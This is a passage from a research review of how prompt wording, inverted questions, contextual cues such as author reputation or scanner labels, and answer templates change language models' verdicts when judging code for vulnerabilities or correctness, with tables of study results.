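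With direct prompts, GPT-3.5 wrote longer responses when it flagged a method than when it called one safe, whether that was right or wrong. Responses ran to about 1,470 characters for correct flags and 1,490 for wrong ones, against about 1,000 for both correct and wrong "safe" verdicts, so a long, detailed explanation is no reason to trust a warning.

### Asking for the absence of flaws

Inverting a question reverses its correct answer, provided that both versions cover the same flaws. For the repaired `read_records`, the correct answer to "Does it contain an integer overflow?" is "no", and the correct answer to "Is it free of integer overflows?" is "yes". "Is this code safe?" is not an exact inversion of the first question, because it also covers the unchecked `fread`.

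Inversion lowered GPT-3.5's F1 for seven of the ten direct wordings, by up to 0.07, but raised it by 0.08 for "Does the code below contain vulnerabilities?" Llama-2 did as well or better on six of the ten. With step-by-step prompts, GPT-3.5 improved on five wordings and got worse on five.

The mixed results for GPT-3.5 make more sense when commands and questions are counted separately. The table shows how many of the 154 methods it flagged on average:

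| Wording | Asked for flaws | Asked for their absence |
|---|---|---|
| Five commands, direct | 131 | 103 |
| Five commands, step by step | 113 | 87 |
| Five questions, direct | 116 | 114 |
| Five questions, step by step | 112 | 127 |

All five commands, in both forms, produced fewer alarms after inversion, probably because GPT-3.5 tended to report whatever it was told to look for. Inverting the questions had no such consistent effect, and Llama-2 showed no similar pattern. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* tests a related contrast between framing a prompt around compliance and framing it around violation, which the next section covers along with other cues.

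Totals can hide changes on individual methods, so Hinrichs and colleagues compared the verdicts method by method for two step-by-step pairs whose totals had shifted a lot. For "Does the code below contain vulnerabilities?" and its inverse, 49 of the 154 methods got different results, and 42 of these were direct contradictions. For "Examine the code below for potential vulnerabilities" and its inverse, the figures were 63 and 52. In both pairs, the remaining differences involved an unclear answer. These two pairs are probably among the least consistent, since the researchers picked them for their large shifts.

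Some of the contradictions may come from ambiguous English. A bare "yes" to "Are there no vulnerabilities?" can mean "yes, there are none" or "yes, there are some". Reading whole responses by hand removes much of this ambiguity, but using a parser to look for "yes" does not. "Is this code free of vulnerabilities?" is a better inverse because it avoids "no" and "not".

### Counting contradictions

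An inversion check consists of asking, in separate conversations, whether each function is vulnerable and whether it is safe, then counting how often each of the four possible pairs of answers occurs. In this invented example, a model with no bias toward "yes" would classify 60 of 100 functions as vulnerable and 40 as safe. The bias makes it answer "yes" to 20% of the questions it would otherwise answer "no".

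| "Is this code vulnerable?" | "Is this code free of vulnerabilities?" | What the answers amount to | Functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Vulnerable | 48 |
| No | Yes | Safe | 32 |
| Yes | Yes | Both vulnerable and safe | 20 |
| No | No | Neither | 0 |

The habit of answering "yes" leads to a "yes" to both questions for 12 of the 60 "vulnerable" functions and 8 of the 40 "safe" ones, but never to a "no" to both. A habit of answering "no" would do the reverse.

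Even without the individual answers, the totals show which way a model leans. A consistent function contributes one "yes", a double yes contributes two and a double no contributes none, so the total number of yeses minus the number of functions equals the double yeses minus the double nos. Here that is 68 + 52 − 100 = 20. A model that guessed at random would have about 25 functions in each row, so the difference would be near zero even though its answers contradicted each other on half the functions. The numbers of double yeses and double nos are therefore worth reporting along with the difference.

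A model that calls all code vulnerable would pass the check, because it would always answer "yes" to the original question and "no" to the inverted one. Only the paired test, which includes repaired functions, would expose this flaw.

GPT-3.5's direct answers contain both kinds of contradiction, so a habit of saying "yes" cannot explain them all. When asked "Do vulnerabilities exist in the following code?", it flagged 138 of the 154 methods, and when asked the inverse, it called 23 safe. These add up to 161, so it must have called at least 7 methods both vulnerable and safe. For "Does the code below contain vulnerabilities?", the same arithmetic shows that it answered "no" to both the original question and its inverse for at least 29 methods.

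Evidence from outside programming is also mixed. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models questions about legal texts. In English, replacing a choice such as "valid or void" with a yes-or-no question raised the number of negative answers by 31% to 203%. Braun concludes that the models lean towards answering "no", whatever that answer means in context.

Braun's own counts don't fit that conclusion well. On 3,394 English items, Llama-3.3-70B answered "yes" 1,289 times when asked whether it agreed with a statement and 3,125 times when asked whether it disagreed. Together that is 1,020 more yeses than items, so it both agreed and disagreed with at least 1,020 statements. Three other models gave 682 to 952 more yeses than items, and only GPT-4o gave slightly fewer. The original choice always named the positive option first, so a preference for the first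 option could account for much of the apparent shift towards "no".

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators (2026)* finds that some models lean strongly to "yes" and others to "no". It scores each model by its accuracy on questions whose right answer is "yes" or its accuracy on those whose right answer is "no", whichever is lower. A model that always gives the same answer therefore scores zero, whatever the mix of questions. The same score would work for yes-or-no questions about code, and it needs no assumption about which way a model leans.

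### Earlier tests and newer models

Researchers noticed unstable answers before anyone tested paraphrases this closely. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023) tested eight models on SecLLMHolmes, a new set of 228 code cases with 17 prompts. GPT-4 judged 27 of 48 handwritten cases correctly with the plainest prompt and 43 with the best ones, but some prompts added definitions, worked examples or reasoning steps, and much of the gain may come from that added information. No prompt was best for every model.

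Two of the prompts used by Ullah and colleagues were nearly the same, but one also told the model it was a "helpful assistant". On one function with an out-of-bounds write, GPT-4 found the flaw in none of ten runs without that line and in six of ten with it. At a temperature of zero, it still never found the flaw without the line, but found it eight times with it. Three of their five best models gave fully repeatable verdicts at that temperature, while GPT-4 and one version of Google's PaLM 2 did not.

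Hinrichs and colleagues repeated part of their study on two newer models, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder, and concluded that these behaved much like the old ones. Average F1 ranged from 0.64 to 0.67 for Qwen and from 0.64 to 0.66 for DeepSeek. On one inverted prompt, Qwen flagged every method for which it gave a verdict. Results for two direct wordings differed by six points for DeepSeek and one for Qwen.

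The rerun used only six of the 40 prompts, chosen because they had scored best before. The six did not include any wording and its inverse in the same form, so the rerun cannot show whether inversion still causes contradictions. Both models are now well behind the current ones.

No known study has repeated the full rewording or inversion experiment on current models. *PentestEval (2025)* tested one paraphrase of each of its prompts on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Qwen-Max and found that its main conclusions held. In one stage, GPT-3.5's recall fell from 0.41 to 0.25, while the other two models' recall changed by only 0.02. This could mean that stronger models are less sensitive to wording, but the tasks were steps in a simulated attack, and a single paraphrase is weak evidence. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested current models on 33 pairs of functions from SecLLMHolmes, but only with their single prompt. GPT-5.2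 labeled both functions correctly in 6% of pairs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 15%.

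## Cues in the prompt that suggest an answer

A prompt can contain cues, which suggest an answer without changing the question or adding evidence from the code. Someone asking about `read_records` might add that a senior engineer wrote it, that a scanner has already passed it, or that false alarms delay the team's releases. None of this affects whether `count * 16` fits in 32 bits. Advice to consider wraparound is a different kind of hint, because it tells the model what to look for.

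Cues often get into prompts unintentionally. Review tools such as PR-Agent and CodeRabbit send the model the title and description of a proposed change along with the code, so whatever the programmer wrote there becomes part of the prompt.

### Framing, anchoring and reputation

Researchers classify these cues with terms from psychology. Framing is the influence of how someone presents a task, such as its purpose or stakes. Anchoring is the influence of an earlier figure or verdict. In a classic experiment, people who had just seen the random number 65 guessed that African countries made up 45% of the United Nations, while people who had seen 10 guessed 25%. The halo effect is the tendency to judge work by an impression of the person who made it, in this case by the author's reputation.

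*Words Speak Louder Than Code* tests two versions of each cue, and each version has a reassuring form and an alarming one:

| Cue | Reassuring form | Alarming form |
|---|---|---|
| Framing by stakes | Recognizing safe code "keeps the development pipeline running smoothly" | Missing vulnerable code can lead to a security breach |
| Framing by task | The model should confirm that the code complies with rules for secure coding | The model should look for "potential violations" of those rules |
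| Anchoring by label | An automated security analysis marked the code SAFE | The analysis marked it VULNERABLE |
| Anchoring by check | The code passed the security checks before merging | The code did not pass them |
| Reputation for security | The author is a principal security engineer, formerly at Google's Project Zero | The author is a newly hired junior developer |
| Reputation for other work | The author has thousands of accepted patches, known for speed | The author is new to the project and had earlier work rejected as inefficient |

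Five of the six versions ask the model whether the code is safe or vulnerable. The sixth, framing by task, changes the request slightly, because code can break a guideline without being vulnerable.

### Eight models and the same code

The researchers kept the code fixed and changed only the text around it. Every prompt asked for the same form of answer: a verdict, a line number and an explanation of at most ten words. The baseline was a neutral prompt that only asked the model to review the code and say whether it was safe or vulnerable.

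Eight models judged 435 flawed C and C++ functions from PrimeVul and the sound version of each. They also judged 1,242 flawed functions in Java and 970 in Python, but these had no sound versions, so only recall can be measured for those two languages. All eight models predate the strongest ones of late 2026.

The recall gap is the recall with the alarming form minus the recall with the reassuring form. A positive gap means that the model followed the cue, and a negative one means that it did the opposite. These are the gaps for C and C++, in percentage points, next to each model's neutral recall in percent:

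| Model | Neutral recall | Framing: stakes | Framing: task | Anchoring: label | Anchoring: check | Reputation: security | Reputation: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1 | 13.6 | 16.9 | 28.1 | 10.1 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| GPT 5.2 | 90.1 | 21.5 | 11.5 | −9.3 | −0.5 | −4.4 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.7 | 19.9 | 5.6 | 4.3 | 7.8 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA 4 | 91.3 | 36.3 | 15.0 | 9.2 | 9.7 | 12.6 | 20.9 |
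| LLaMA 3.3 | 52.2 | 35.0 | 29.7 | 40.9 | 20.4 | 17.6 | 45.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 32.6 | 19.8 | 22.0 | 25.4 | 16.6 | 16.9 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 39.3 | 25.5 | 30.4 | 27.7 | 9.7 | 21.6 | 11.2 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 81.6 | 29.7 | 26.0 | −9.4 | 21.6 | 23.5 | 25.5 |

Framing was the only cue that shifted every model's answers in the expected direction, and it did so in all three languages. Reputation had little effect on the three commercial models (Claude, GPT and Gemini) in C and C++, but a large effect on the open models.

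Average susceptibility was 33.2% for framing, 23.5% for anchoring and 18.4% for reputation. These figures are easy to misread because susceptibility is the size of the gap divided by the model's neutral recall. For framing by stakes, susceptibility was 24% for GPT 5.2 (21.5 / 90.1) and 67% for LLaMA 3.3 (35.0 / 52.2). LLaMA 3.3's figure is higher partly because it found far fewer flaws with the neutral prompt. In C and C++, the average gaps were about 22 percentage points for framing, 16 for anchoring and 14 for reputation.

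Most of these gaps are too large to be chance. The gap was statistically significant in 133 of the 144 combinations of model, cue version and language, and nine of the other 11 involved reputation cues. When the researchers repeated the experiment three times on a smaller set of functions, the gaps had a standard deviation of about three points between runs.

### Reassurance and alarm are not equally strong

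The gaps alone do not show whether the reassuring form lowered recall or the alarming form raised it. For framing, the answer depends on the version. This table gives recall in percent for the C and C++ functions:

| Model | Neutral | Benefit of clearing safe code | Cost of missing a flaw | Verify compliance | Find violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1 | 53.5 | 67.1 | 75.5 | 92.4 |
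| GPT 5.2 | 90.1 | 69.1 | 90.5 | 82.7 | 94.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.7 | 73.6 | 93.5 | 91.2 | 96.7 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 39.3 | 16.7 | 42.2 | 45.1 | 75.5 |
| Average of all eight | 69.0 | 43.6 | 68.8 | 65.5 | 85.1 |

Adding a sentence about the benefit of clearing safe code lowered average recall by 25 points, while a warning about security breaches barely changed it. The researchers suggest that models already associate a security review with preventing breaches, so the warning adds nothing. Keeping the pipeline moving is not normally a goal of such a review, so mentioning it gives the model a new reason to answer "safe".

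With framing by task, asking for violations raised average recall by 16 points, while asking for compliance lowered it by less than four. Qwen3 Coder gained 36 points and DeepSeek V3.1 gained 32, but GPT 5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and LLaMA 4 gained only four to six, since they already found over 90% of the flaws. The models also flagged more of the sound functions, though some of those flags may be fair answers to a broader question about "potential violations". The result still fits what Hinrichs and colleagues saw in the much older GPT-3.5, which tended to report whatever it was commanded to look for.

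Labeling code SAFE lowered recall, but replacing the label with the milder statement that the code had passed its checks removed most of the drop. Claude Sonnet 4.6's recall, for example, was 12 points lower than with a neutral prompt when the label was used, but only two points lower with the milder statement. Alarming cues, by contrast, anchored most models about as strongly in milder wording as they did as labels.

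In the security version of the reputation cue, naming a famous author changed recall more than naming an inexperienced one. For DeepSeek, Mistral and the two LLaMA models, naming the principal security engineer lowered recall by 7 to 18 points, while naming the junior developer raised it by 3 to 6.

The other version of the reputation cue produced the largest gap. LLaMA 3.3 found 39% of the flaws when the prompt described the author as the established contributor and 85% when it described the author as the newcomer. The newcomer's description mentions "memory bottlenecks", which may have steered the model towards memory errors. But the same wording also produced gaps of 25 points in Java and 19 in Python, where such errors are rarer, so the mention of memory can hardly be the whole cause.

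An explicit verdict also had more effect than the code author's reputation in an earlier experiment on a different task. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) asked models whether solutions to programming exercises were correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognized 79% of wrong C++ solutions as wrong. Adding the comment "correct code" reduced this to 64%, while a comment saying that an expert had written the code left it almost unchanged, at 80%.

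### Models that react in reverse

GPT 5.2 was more critical of code when the prompt attributed it to a principal security engineer. Its recall rose from 90% to 94%, but stayed at about 90% when the prompt named a junior developer. It called 23 flawed functions "safe" when they were attributed to the junior developer but "vulnerable" when they were attributed to the engineer, and did the reverse for only 5.

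When the prompt stated that an automated analysis had marked the code VULNERABLE, GPT 5.2's recall fell by nine points instead of rising, and the label SAFE had almost no effect. Mistral Small 3 showed a similar reversal, but only with explicit labels. When told that the code had failed its checks, it flagged more flaws, as expected. The researchers do not know why some models react this way. Users therefore cannot predict the direction of a cue's effect from its wording alone.

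The table of gaps shows almost no effect of reputation on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but individual verdicts did change. The model called 12 flawed functions "safe" when they were attributed to the engineer and "vulnerable" when they were attributed to the junior, and it did the reverse for 15 others. The net difference is three functions out of 435, or 0.7 points. The researchers interpret this as two real effects that nearly cancel, but some of the 27 flips are probably due to chance. Running the same prompt twice and counting the flips would show how many to expect by chance.

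Comparing each author with the neutral prompt gives better evidence that reputation affects Claude. Its recall was 83% for the engineer and 82% for the junior, compared with 73% when no author was named, and it also flagged more sound functions for both. In Java, its recall was 54% with no author, 61% for the junior and 71% for the engineer. Naming either author made Claude flag more code, and comparing the two only with each other would miss much of this effect. The other version of the reputation cue had no such effect. When the author was the established contributor or the newcomer, Claude found no more flaws in C and C++ than with no author named, and its recall in Python fell from 65% to 62% and 59%, respectively.

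### Why some flaws are more affected

The researchers sorted the 14 most common flaw types in the C and C++ set into two groups. Flaws in the first group have a visible pattern, such as a write beyond the end of a buffer or a double free (releasing the same memory twice). Finding flaws in the second requires reasoning about the program's state, such as which values a variable can hold or whether an object still exists. Integer overflow belongs to the second group. In `read_records`, `count * 16u` looks ordinary, and the reader sees the flaw only after working out what happens when `count` is large.

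| Cue | Average gap, flaws that need reasoning | Average gap, flaws with a visible pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | 17.0 | 8.6 |
| Anchoring | 16.8 | 10.5 |
| Framing by task | 23.2 | 18.0 |
| Framing by stakes | 25.7 | 24.8 |

The likely explanation is that a visible pattern gives the model strong evidence for its verdict of "safe" or "vulnerable", so a weak cue in the prompt cannot change it. When a flaw takes reasoning to find, the model is less certain, and the same cue can be enough to change the verdict. Research outside programming supports this. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) reports Temkit's finding that the tone of earlier turns in a conversation shifted the later judgments of 12 models, most of all on items they were uncertain about.

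A strong enough cue affects both flaws with a visible pattern and flaws without one, as framing by stakes did. Part of the difference between the two groups also comes from how much room each had to improve. In four models, average recall with a neutral prompt was 91% for flaws with a visible pattern and 79% for the others, so asking the model to find violations could raise recall more in the second group.

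The ranking of individual bug types is less certain than the difference between the groups. The average reputation gap was 24 points for division by zero and only 5 for double free, but some types in the set have few functions. Integer overflow ranked third for anchoring and last for framing by stakes, although its gap was 18 points in both.

### When a cue is real information

Some cues may deserve attention. Suppose a scanner marks 80% of flawed functions and 20% of sound ones as vulnerable. If a function is equally likely to be flawed or sound, a mark raises the chance of a flaw to 80%. A reviewer who cannot decide from the code alone would be right to take the mark into account. A junior developer's code may also deserve a closer look.

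*Words Speak Louder Than Code* reports that false positives rose almost as much as recall, although closer inspection should not produce more alarms on sound code. Naming a respected author also made several models miss flaws they had found without the name, even though the author's reputation does not remove a flaw.

The explanations support the same conclusion. GPT 5.2 called nine flawed functions vulnerable only when the prompt named the principal engineer as the author, and it identified the real flaw in just two of them. In one case, the flaw was a missing check for duplicate names, which could crash the program, but GPT 5.2 reported a dangling pointer (a pointer to memory no longer in use) that did not exist. The ten-word limit may have made some explanations worse, but it does not account for an invented flaw.

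This reply shows that the models did not inspect the code more carefully, but it does not show that giving weight to a scanner's verdict is always a mistake. A reviewer who sensibly trusted a good scanner would also flag more sound code whenever the scanner was wrong. The labels in the experiment were uninformative because every function received both in turn, but the models could not have detected this. The objection is weakest for framing by stakes, because the cost of a delayed release gives no information about whether a particular function has a flaw.

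Reputation is partly informative and partly misleading for people too. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers review four pieces of code and varied the author's supposed rank. The engineers rated the same code as slightly less secure when they were told the author was junior. Butler and colleagues used earlier data on reviews at Google to estimate, very roughly, that this bias could explain a third of the extra criticism that junior programmers receive. The rest could reflect real differences in their work.

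In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested cues that models could check against the code. They gave models notes from a program that lists the checks protecting each operation in a C or C++ function, and made some of the notes false. A note that an earlier line limits `count` in `read_records` would be a false assurance, and a note that the repaired version has no such limit would be a false alarm.

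False assurances significantly lowered detection of real flaws in 5 of 11 model configurations, by 11 to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy on repaired functions. They raised one DeepSeek model's accuracy from 67% to 79%, because the model examined the line in question and found the check. That model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. It refuted about three-quarters of each kind when a separate prompt asked it to check each claim, so it could usually recognize a false assurance but often did not check the claim unless asked.

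This also helps explain why a bare VULNERABLE label, which gives the model no specific claim to test, produced many false positives in other models. A scanner's warning is therefore more useful in a prompt when it includes the line and the supposed fault. A scanner's statement that code is safe needs to be checked separately.

Including a scanner's verdict in the prompt causes a problem when a team wants a second opinion from the model, even if the scanner is accurate. If the model agrees with the verdict, the two results are not independent, and the team may count the same evidence twice.

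### What reduces the effect

Telling a model to ignore a cue often fails. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) showed models a random earlier score next to a text they were about to rate from 0 to 5. Seven of eight models gave lower ratings when the score they saw was low. In the case they tested, neither an instruction to disregard the score nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the overall shift. The shift was smallest for code reviews, averaging 0.05 points against about 0.3 for other texts, but the study included only five code reviews.

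Liu and Gao tried wording that presented the tool's assurances as claims to verify. When the assurances were false, this wording raised accuracy from 64% to 82% on the functions they had used to choose it, but only from 38% to 45% on new functions, a gain that could be due to chance.

Stating the relevant engineering principles before deciding worked better in a study of software-engineering choices. *Mitigating Prompt-Induced Cognitive Biases in General-Purpose AI for Software Engineering* (Sovrano, Dominici and Bacchelli, 2026) tested added instructions on 2,368 two-option dilemmas from an existing benchmark. Each dilemma had a neutral version and one with a cue, such as a remark that one option had worked well before. The study measured sensitivity as the share of dilemmas in which the model's choice changed between the two versions.

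| Added instruction | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| Reason step by step | 16.1% |
| Avoid cognitive bias | 10.3% |
| State the relevant best practices and use them | 7.2% |
| State the best practices and avoid bias | 6.3% |

The reported reduction of about 51%, shown in the last row, comes from combining the principles with a warning. The principles alone produced a reduction of 44%.

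However, the method made models more sensitive to hindsight, where the prompt reveals how a decision turned out, probably because the models chose principles that justified the known outcome. The reductions in sensitivity were not statistically significant for anchoring, for the most complex dilemmas, or for some of the six models. Framing still changed about 15% of choices with the best instructions. When Sovrano and colleagues let two models answer freely on 40 dilemmas that the method had previously fixed, the cue still changed 28% of one model's recommendations and 30% of the other's, compared with 40% without the method.

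None of these dilemmas asked a model to find a flaw in code or tested the effect of the author's reputation, and the six models were inexpensive. The method may carry over to security reviews, but if the user writes a principle such as "a size calculated from outside input must fit its type", the prompt reveals the flaw in `read_records`. Asking the model to state the principles for code that allocates memory avoids part of that problem.

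In tests on code, checking a claim in a separate prompt has been more reliable than warning the model. Liu and Gao first had the model compare each note with the code, then gave it the results, including any claims the code contradicted, and asked for a final verdict. On 300 new pairs, this raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 54% to 66% when the notes gave false assurances, and did not reduce it when the notes were true. A second model, Qwen-Plus, gained six points, which was not statistically significant. The method doubles the number of requests.

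The simplest remedy is to leave the cue out. Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, found that removing descriptions, commit messages and comments restored detection in reviews where this text had misled the model. But a description may also explain what a change is supposed to do, and removing it loses that information. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* proposes, but does not test, using one prompt with only the code to check security and another that includes the description to check whether the code does what its author intended.

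## Asking for reasons, fixes or a one-word verdict

A prompt also sets the form of the answer. For `read_records`, the user can request the single word "vulnerable" or "safe", a verdict followed by reasons, reasons followed by a verdict, or an explanation with a repaired function. The user can also put labelled examples before the question, or collect several replies and take the majority verdict.

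The order of verdict and reasons can matter because a language model writes from beginning to end, so reasons written after the verdict cannot have influenced it. If the reasons come first, the model may work out that `count * 16` wraps around before it gives a verdict. Many current models produce hidden reasoning before the visible reply, so even their one-word answers can follow a long analysis.

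### Five templates on the same code

Camarato and colleagues compared five prompt templates on 6,074 code samples from 1,000 recorded vulnerabilities. About half the samples were flawed and half repaired, in 16 programming languages. The templates were:

- Plain: the model acts as a security auditor and keeps any explanation brief.
- Labelled examples: the prompt first shows short functions marked VULNERABLE or SAFE, such as one that copies a message without checking its length, and its repaired version.
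- Step by step: the model considers inputs, validation, memory handling and injection risks in turn.
- Adaptive: the model reasons at length only about complex code, such as pointer arithmetic.
- Voting: the model answers the adaptive prompt five times, and a label needs at least three votes.

In the main experiment, every template required the verdict on the first line. These are the results for CodeLlama and Gemma, with the average abstention rate of all five models, in percent:

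| Template | CodeLlama recall | CodeLlama precision | Gemma recall | Gemma precision | Average abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 86.5 | 49.2 | 6.0 | 54.5 | 7.8 |
| Labelled examples | 70.4 | 49.2 | 6.3 | 64.6 | 11.2 |
| Step by step | 68.5 | 49.5 | 42.0 | 48.8 | 7.3 |
| Adaptive | 27.9 | 49.2 | 5.7 | 49.3 | 10.7 |
| Voting | 47.6 | 49.1 | 48.6 | 51.3 | 55.2 |

Recall ranged from 6% to 87%, while precision mostly stayed near 50%, the rate random flagging would give on this set. The exception is Gemma's 64.6% precision, but that figure is based on only 297 flags. The templates mainly changed how readily the models flagged code as vulnerable.

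The step-by-step template had the highest average F1, at 0.465 compared with 0.401 for the plain template. The whole gain came from Gemma, and the average of the other four models fell slightly. The written reasoning cannot have caused the gain, because it came after the verdict. The template's list of things to check is a more likely cause. No combination of model and template reached 0.67, the F1 score for flagging everything.

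Labelled examples helped some models and hurt others. They raised DeepSeek-Coder's recall from 22% to 50% and its precision by two points, but lowered CodeLlama's recall by 16 points.

The adaptive template lowered recall below the step-by-step level for all five models, though the difference was tiny for DeepSeek-Coder. Camarato and colleagues suggest that the instruction to reason only when necessary made models more likely to answer "safe". But when they ran the same templates on 1,232 of the samples, CodeLlama's F1 with the adaptive template was 0.633, compared with 0.356 in the main experiment. The smaller sample can hardly explain such a gap. The step-by-step template again had the best average on this subset, so the evidence for its lead is stronger than the evidence that the adaptive template performs badly.

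All five models are small and from an older generation, and the study used only one template for each strategy. A different step-by-step prompt or a current model could give a different ranking.

### When no verdict arrives

Voting produced no verdict on 55% of the samples, ranging from 39% for Gemma to 76% for Falcon. If all five votes are readable, one of the two labels always gets at least three, so each abstention requires at least one unreadable vote. Camarato and colleagues attribute the abstentions to disagreement among the five replies, which cannot cause them on its own. Gemma had returned a readable verdict on every sample when it answered the adaptive prompt only once.

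On the smaller set of 1,232 samples, voting left only about 8% without a verdict. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but a plausible cause is a fault in how the main experiment collected or counted votes. The 55% figure is therefore poor evidence against voting in general.

Camarato and colleagues also report an "effective F1", which multiplies F1 by the share of samples that received a verdict. Voting has an F1 of 0.420 and an effective F1 of 0.197. The measure penalizes abstentions on flawed code twice, because their recall already counts those abstentions as misses.

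Voting did better in *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of blockchain proposals whose descriptions conceal what their code does. Three votes raised recall from 93.2% to 97.7%, and further votes added nothing. More votes cannot correct a model whose usual answer is wrong, as *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) points out for science questions. If a model wrongly flags a sound function in 60% of independent runs, a majority of five will flag it 68% of the time. Real runs also tend to share errors, which a later section covers.

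The smaller set served mainly to test where the verdict should go. When the verdict moved from the first line to the last, average abstention rose from 9.2% to 32.6% and average F1 fell from 0.403 to 0.344. With the step-by-step template, Mistral's abstention rate rose from 0.2% to 50.0%.

A limit of 250 tokens per reply probably contributed, because a model that used them all on reasons never reached the last line. When Cichoń and Dmitruk raised a similar cap, GPT-5.2 stopped leaving out verdicts. Putting the reasons first also helped in a few cases. DeepSeek-Coder's F1 with the plain template rose from 0.083 to 0.413, even though it abstained more often. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well the models would have judged with enough tokens to finish.

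A parser can record a clear explanation as an abstention. Suppose a model writes, "The length check makes this safe. Without it, the function would be vulnerable." A person would read this as "safe", but the full parser finds words for both verdicts and records UNKNOWN. Camarato and colleagues published no separate scores for their three parser levels, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Missing verdicts are much rarer in current models. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review proposed code changes and return a fixed-format block with "pass" or "fail". Opus 5.5 returned a readable verdict in all 270 reviews. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 together failed to do so in 15 of 540.

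### Does reasoning improve the verdict?

When asked for a one-word verdict, older open models sometimes gave almost the same answer whatever the code. *Reasoning with LLMs for Zero-Shot Vulnerability Detection* (Zibaeirad, 2025) tested ten such models on code from 593 vulnerabilities in projects such as the Linux kernel, before and after repair. The plain prompt named a CWE and required "yes" or "no". Four models flagged less than 6% of the vulnerable code, and two flagged about 90%.

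The most elaborate prompt required written reasoning, a second look at the conclusion, a confidence score and a severity rating. With this prompt, each of the ten models flagged between 45% and 72% of the flawed code. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 58% on flawed code and from 34% to 58% on repaired code. 9.1% of answers were unclear, compared with 20.3% for a step-by-step prompt without the second look.

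The gain on repaired code is doubtful. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B answered "yes" for only 0.3% of the flawed samples, so it should have been right about nearly all the repaired ones, but the paper reports 49.9% accuracy on them. Several other models show the same mismatch under the plain prompt, which suggests a scoring error.

Shen and colleagues offer better evidence that more work before the verdict can help a model tell wrong code from correct code. They gave the Claude models 90 changes to the web framework Django, 55 wrong and 35 correct, and varied a setting that controls how much effort the model uses. Opus 5.5 accepted 37 of the wrong changes at low effort and 25 at high effort, and it rejected 2 of the correct ones at each setting. If higher effort had only made the model more likely to reject any change, it would probably have rejected more of the correct ones too.

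Every review without hidden reasoning ended in a pass, including six in which Opus at low effort reviewed a wrong change. The effort setting also affects how often the model runs tests, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The labels are uncertain for 32 of the 55 changes marked wrong, because the original request may not require what the failing test checks.

### Explanations, fixes and the rejection of correct code

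Asking for reasons and a fix can make a model reject correct code. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) gave three models more than 700 short Python tasks, each with a correct solution, from the public sets HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. The models had to say whether the code met the stated requirement. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and a "full" prompt asked for an explanation and, if the answer was no, a fix.

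GPT-4o rejected 48% of the correct HumanEval solutions when asked only for a verdict, 78% when it also had to explain, and 89% with the full prompt. On the other two sets, the full prompt raised its rejection rate by about 33 points. Only GPT-4o's accuracy fell by the roughly 20 to 40 points that the paper describes as a general result. Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 0 to 6 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 2 to 11.

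With only correct code in the test, the higher rejection rate could have come with better detection of real bugs. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, therefore added a buggy version of each solution and tested five models. Their paper calls the rejection of correct code a "false negative" because it treats "meets the requirement" as the positive answer. In the terms used here, it is a false positive. These are the HumanEval results, in percent:

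| Model | Correct code rejected: verdict only | With reasons | With reasons and a fix | Buggy code accepted: verdict only | With reasons | With reasons and a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 | 8.5 | 7.3 | 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 | 17.1 | 6.7 | 6.1 |
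| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 | 31.1 | 48.8 | 6.7 | 14.6 | 4.9 |

With the full prompt, GPT-4o caught 4 more buggy programs than with the verdict-only prompt, but it also rejected 77 more correct ones. On MBPP, its rejection rate for correct code rose from 36% to 88%. A team might accept that many false alarms if a single missed bug would be a disaster, but most teams would soon stop reading the reports.

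Current models may do much better. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, Opus 5.5 rejected only 6% of the correct Django changes. The prompt allowed rejection only for an unmet requirement or a significant functional defect, and treated remarks about style or speed as feedback. The model could also run tests. Nobody has separated the effects of the newer model, the tools and the prompt.

### What the models said was wrong

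Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct code. In 48.2% of them, the model claimed that the algorithm was faulty or a step was missing, often without giving an input on which the code would fail. In another 14.1%, it invented a requirement, as it would if it rejected the repaired `read_records` for not logging errors. It claimed a boundary error, such as `<` where `<=` belonged, in 13.2% and misread the requirement in 11.7%. Complaints about style and speed were rare.

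Explanations are unreliable even when the verdict is right. When models correctly rejected buggy code under the full prompt, their explanations described the right symptom in over 90% of cases, but the right type of bug in only 38% to 75%, depending on the model and task set. GPT-4o judged whether the explanations were right, so the exact figures are uncertain.

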